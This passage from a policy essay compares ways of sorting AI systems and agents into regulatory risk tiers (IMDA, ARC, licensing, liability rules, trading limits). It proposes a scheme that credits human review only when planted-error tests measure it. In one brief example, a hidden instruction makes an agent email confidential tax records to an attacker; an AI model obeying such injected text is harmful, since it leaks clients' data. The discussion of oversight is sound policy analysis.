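Of these criteria, directness produces the least sensible tiers. A thermostat falls in the strictest tier because nobody approves its decisions, even though its worst likely mistake is a cold room. A chatbot that might help someone start an epidemic falls in the least strict tier.

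Ranking by stakes puts the sepsis alert at the top, which seems right, since a missed case can kill a patient within days. But it ranks the chatbot with the thermostat because answering biology questions is not a listed use. It also ranks a purchasing agent with a £50 spending limit the same as one with full access to the company's bank account.

Compute and developer size both single out the chatbot, but they rank the sepsis alert last or tied for last. That would be a serious mistake in a general system of tiers, though this criticism doesn't apply to Ball and Ramakrishnan, who leave narrow software to other laws. The developer test also ranks the start-up's agent with the thermostat, but would put the same product at the top if the large company had built it.

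Combining stakes with directness fixes the thermostat's ranking but not the chatbot's. On the 2014 medical grid, applied loosely to all four systems, the sepsis alert is in category III because it drives care in a critical situation. The thermostat acts by itself in a non-serious situation, so it scores 1 + 3 − 2, which puts it in category II. Even if the chatbot has the top score for severity, it scores 3 + 1 − 2 and is also in category II, because systems that leave the decision to the user score lower on the grid, even when the user is the source of the danger.

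Capability therefore works better as the basis for separate duties, which no amount of human review can reduce, than as another number in the same score. The EU already has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models and for providers of high-risk systems. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models contains extensive measures against misuse, while the Act itself contains relatively little about it.

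Developer size pairs well with capability, because a large company can afford the tests and it controls much of what could go wrong. Directness pairs well with stakes, because a human check matters more when mistakes are serious. The two pairs can apply to the same product without conflicting. For the purchasing agent, the large company would test the model for dangerous knowledge, which the start-up lacks the expertise and access to do well. The start-up would have to show how often its agent buys the wrong thing, which the large company cannot know.

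## How tiers for agents could be built

Before a start-up can show how often its purchasing agent buys the wrong thing, somebody has to decide which of the agent's actions need such proof, and how much. Researchers, companies and Singapore's government have suggested several ways to sort agents. All are voluntary or still proposals.

### What the existing designs measure

Some designs rank systems by autonomy. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, by Harvard researchers, proposes a series of levels to replace the usual division between software that assists and software that acts alone. According to *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, such levels should depend on who monitors patients and responds to events, whether anyone can take over, and where the software operates. An insulin pump used on a single ward with a nurse on call would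 presumably rank below one that works for any patient anywhere, even though both act without a person's approval.

This combines how directly the software acts with how many kinds of situations it handles. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* separates the two by listing the clinical tasks and conditions each level covers.

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* puts agents that only suggest on its lowest level and agents that draft something for a person to sign on the next. The IMDRF's newer scale doesn't make this distinction. An insulin reference value and an unsigned order would therefore be on different levels in the survey. It suggests extra controls for drafts, including a record of edits and, for high-impact drafts, a standard checklist. A checklist might help a reviewer catch more errors, but a completed checklist doesn't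 show how many errors she missed.

Other designs are based on what the agent can do. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Its risk factors include the agent's access to sensitive data, whether the agent can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions.

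*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also considers whether people could recover from a failure, but it assigns tiers by field. Healthcare is in the top tier and scheduling is two tiers lower, so it is unclear where an agent that schedules hospital appointments belongs.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) turns a list of risk factors into a score. The user rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and how many people a failure could affect. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, so low ratings on other dimensions can't offset one dangerous feature.

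The drawback is that every added dimension gives an agent another chance of a 3. If it had a 10% chance on each of the twelve, and the chances were independent, its chance of reaching the top tier would be

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

or 72%. In Liu and colleagues' sample ratings, four of seven types of agent are in the top tier and none is in the lowest. Even a tool that only suggests code is in the middle tier. The formula also includes the average score, but the average never changes the result. One score of 2 is enough for the middle tier, and an agent with no score above 1 can't average more than 1.

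The sample ratings also show how much an agent's tier depends on who scores it. Liu and colleagues put agents that make purchases and payments in the middle tier. They gave these agents a 1 for action authority, the score for software that only reads or advises, although they define a 3 as "full transaction execution authority". A 3 would have put the agents in the top tier.

ARC rates a whole agent, which might both answer questions about stationery and run the payroll. Dayos, an automation company that IMDA uses as a case study, instead rates each type of request its IT support agent receives. Dayos considers how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

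| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, requests for access | Act without an engineer, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix that an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

This design is the most useful one to a regulator, because the same agent can have different duties for different actions. But Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, when they are only partly reversible. If the agent gives the wrong employee access to a folder, an auditor can withdraw the access two weeks later, but the employee may already have read the files. The agent asks only the employee who made the request to confirm its proposal, so confirmation doesn't protect against requests that the company should refuse.

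### Who assigns the tier

Under both ARC and Singapore's framework, the organisation that uses an agent assesses it. Singapore's framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. In ARC, the lowest tier calls for controls such as documentation and audit logs, while the highest calls for outside validation, reports to regulators and possibly board approval. An organisation that underrates its agent's risk therefore saves money, as a manufacturer does by declaring a modest purpose for its product.

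A licensing board would be more independent. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose licensing medical AI somewhat like clinicians. As Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes the process, a system would first pass tests of defined skills and then work under supervision in an accredited health system. Its licence would list the functions the system may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. A board could suspend the licence or require changes to the model.

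Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel support a similar plan, which Bergman explains in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*. An AI system for primary care would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. After a supervised period in a clinic, it might get a one- or two-year licence to take medical histories and recommend next steps there, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

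A licence for one setting has an advantage over a general approval because the software's accuracy and its reviewers' diligence both vary between hospitals. But an exam tests only the system. The supervised period, like the one in Utah's pilot, could also test the reviewers, but only if somebody checks how many of the system's mistakes they miss.

*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published with Bressman and colleagues' paper, raises the practical difficulties of deciding who is responsible for the system and finding regulators with enough expertise. Responsibility is harder to assign for a medical agent than for a single doctor because the agent may combine one company's model with another's training and a third's plug-ins. Licensing would also be hard to extend to office work, which has no established exam or board.

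Courts could instead assign responsibility after something goes wrong. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes five levels of autonomy for this purpose. Users would bear most of the liability at the lower levels, and developers would bear more as users had less control.

The model is British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for how it drives itself, and responsibility passes to the company behind the system. A 2018 law has insurers compensate victims quickly and then lets them recover the money from whoever was at fault.

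Interface acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Self-driving cars need official authorisation before use on British roads, and agents don't. No such cars were in use there when Interface published the brief in April 2025, so nobody knew how well the liability rules would work. Users free of liability might also deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, so Interface would leave them responsible for choosing an agent sensibly and overseeing it where they can.

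Interface hopes that developers would add approval steps and other controls to reduce their liability. But if users approve 86% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's planted test, an approval button could leave users, instead of developers, to bear the losses from most mistakes without preventing those mistakes. Courts could avoid this by asking how many errors ordinary users catch with the developer's controls, instead of whether the product had an approval button.

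### Limits and stop controls in trading

Trading programs can place orders far faster than people could approve them, so financial regulators rely on automatic limits. The European Union's technical standard for algorithmic trading, which has applied since 2018, requires firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders before they reach the market. Firms must also cap the number of messages a program sends. After a set number of repeated trades, the program has to switch off until a designated employee restarts it. Firms must have a "kill" function that can cancel all their open orders at once.

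The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012 because it lacked adequate controls. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and the old code on that server sent out millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million under a rule that requires brokers to have such controls. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so it would have lost about $50 million even if a supervisor had shut the program off after five minutes. A limit on the total value of orders could have stopped the program automatically.

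Limits are easy to set for trades because every order has a price and a quantity, but they can also work for some office tasks. In another of IMDA's case studies, the data company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware outside the agent blocks anything above the ceiling, regardless of the agent's reasoning or any instructions from an attacker. IMDA prefers fixed controls like this to written instructions, particularly for riskier actions.

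An email has no price or quantity, so a numerical limit on emails is less useful. But a company can control whom the agent writes to, what it attaches and whether it can choose its own words.

### An illustrative scheme

A regulator could combine these ideas by assigning a tier to each action an agent is allowed to take. The following scheme is only an illustration, and its thresholds are invented. An action's starting tier depends on the worst loss the agent could realistically cause with it before somebody looks at what it has done.

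| Tier | Worst loss before somebody looks | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under £100 | Keep logs |
| 2 | £100 to £1,000 | Also enforce action limits and provide a stop control |
| 3 | £1,000 to £10,000 | Also test the system alone on whole tasks, and report incidents |
| 4 | Over £10,000, or injury, or loss of a job, home or benefit | Also have an outsider check the tests before anyone turns the permission on |

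The system passes the test if it makes no more wrong actions than the people or the process it would replace.

Human review can lower the tier, but only if the organisation has measured the pass-through rate, *p*, which is the share of errors that nobody stops. Each step up among the first three tiers represents about ten times as much harm, and stopping nine errors in ten cuts harm by a factor of ten, so a *p* of 0.1 or less lowers the tier by one. To account for reversibility, the scheme also counts errors as stopped if somebody undoes them before they cause harm. Without a measurement, the scheme treats *p* as 1 even if a person signs every action. Directness therefore affects the tier only when a reviewer would have caught errors.

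The same rule could apply to automatic checks. Anthropic's classifier, with a *p* of 0.11 in the planted test, would just miss the threshold.

This reverses the IMDRF's N81, which gives credit for a declared reviewer but presumably not for a built-in maximum dose. Here, an enforced limit lowers the starting tier because it caps the possible loss, while a claim of review does not change the tier until someone tests it.

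To earn the reduction, the organisation would have to test the system and its reviewers together by planting errors. It could be 95% confident that *p* was at most 0.1 if reviewers caught all of 29 planted errors, or all but one of 46. A reduction of two tiers would need a *p* of at most 0.01, so reviewers would have to catch all of 299 planted errors. Few organisations would attempt that test, but it is a reasonable requirement for a claim that reviewers miss only one error in a hundred.

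An organisation could cheat by planting obvious errors, warning the reviewers or testing only its most careful employee. A regulator could reduce cheating by requiring that the errors be based on real mistakes from the logs, that tests be unannounced, and that reviewers be chosen at random from everyone who approves that type of action. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take. Like approval rates, these figures can't establish *p*, but a fall in average review time from a minute to five seconds would be a good reason to repeat the test.

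A company might also try to cheat by splitting a £9,000 payment into 100 payments of £90, so that each seemed to belong in tier 1. This wouldn't work, because the tier depends on the total loss before somebody looks. For the same reason, a company that spread the payments among ten agents would have to add them together.

Permissions can also be more dangerous in combination. If an agent can read clients' tax records and also send email, an attacker might use a hidden instruction to make it send him the records. Sending an email would then belong in tier 4, although it might be in tier 1 for an agent that can't read anything confidential. An action's tier therefore has to depend partly on what the agent can see.

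The organisation would have to reassess an action whenever the agent gained a tool, a permission or a new underlying model. Liu and colleagues and IMDA both recommend reassessment after important changes. IMDA would allow a lighter review for a small change to the agent's instructions than for a new model or more autonomy. Knight Capital's loss is a reason to be careful with that distinction, since a technician might have considered code missing from one server a small matter.

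The thermostat from the comparison of rival systems would be in tier 1, and an unsupervised insulin pump would be in tier 4. Separate duties would still have to cover dangerous answers from the biology chatbot.

### One office agent in three settings

Suppose a firm with twelve employees gives an agent access to a mailbox that contains only messages from suppliers. The agent can work in any of three settings, and the office manager checks the bank statement every Friday.

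| Action | Reads only | Asks each time | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise invoices | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Email suppliers | Off | Tier 3: any wording | Tier 1: fixed acknowledgements only |
| Pay suppliers | Off | Tier 3: up to £8,000 a week | Tier 2: up to £900 a week, to known accounts |

In the middle setting, the manager approves every payment and email, but nobody has measured how many errors she catches. The agent might pay £8,000 to the wrong accounts or accept a £5,000 quotation for furniture that nobody wants. Both actions are therefore in tier 3.

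The firm tests how well she reviews payments. Over several weeks, it plants 46 wrong payments among the real ones and blocks the planted ones from leaving the bank. She misses 12, so her *p* is about 0.26 and payments stay in tier 3. The vendor then redesigns the approval screen to show each invoice beside the supplier's usual bank details and typical amounts. In a second test with new errors, she misses only one, and payments move down to tier 2.

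Payments made under standing permission are in tier 2 without any test of the manager, because the bank refuses anything over the weekly limit. The two arrangements carry similar risks. A reviewer who stops nine in ten errors leaves about £800 of the £8,000 exposed, compared with £900 under the lower limit.

The emails show a larger difference. The agent can write anything when the manager reads every draft, and she might approve a bad commitment without noticing it. When the agent sends messages by itself, it can only confirm that an invoice has arrived. The more autonomous setting is therefore in the lower tier, whereas the medical scale would put it in the higher one. If the firm wanted the agent to negotiate prices without asking, that would be in tier 3 or 4, depending on how much the agent could commit the firm to spend.

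The scheme puts summaries from the reading-only setting in tier 1 because it assumes that the manager pays from the original invoices. If she starts copying amounts and account numbers from the summaries instead, an error in either will lead to a wrong payment. The agent's settings and logs won't show that she is doing this. If the vendor learns that many customers do this, it should have to treat the summaries as payment instructions.

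Small firms might object to the time this takes. If each planted error takes five minutes to prepare, 46 take just under four hours, and a second test takes as long again. A firm that can't spare the time can lower its spending limit instead. The vendor can test the system alone, once for many customers, but the results may not hold for a firm with unusual invoices. Bergman makes the same point about hospitals, citing the Epic sepsis model. Before relying on the vendor's figures, such a firm could compare the agent's proposals with the firm's own past payments.

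The harder problem is that users grant permissions themselves. Six months later, the manager might raise the limit from £900 to £3,000 because the agent keeps stopping. Payments would then move to tier 3, and the firm would need tests of the system alone. She is unlikely to look up the rules before changing a setting, so the vendor's software should calculate the new tier and hold the change until the evidence is on file. According to IMDA, the drug company MSD is taking a similar approach by building automatic enforcement of its policies before it allows agents at its highest levels of autonomy.

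Software can also limit how long a permission lasts. In Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's case studies, permission to edit files expires at the end of a session, while permission to run a command can last for a whole project. The agent can still ask again if a previously allowed command looks suspicious. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. An employee who isn't allowed to pay the firm's invoices couldn't let the agent pay them.

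Home users can't reasonably be expected to plant errors among the actions they approve. The vendor would have to test a sample of its users or set default limits low enough that their review didn't matter. Some users will want to raise or remove those limits, and there is a fair case for letting them risk their own money. The vendor could be liable for mistakes within the default limits, and the user for any further loss that changing them made possible. Users should not be able to waive the limits that protect other people, such as a tenant whose rent payments the user's agent handles.
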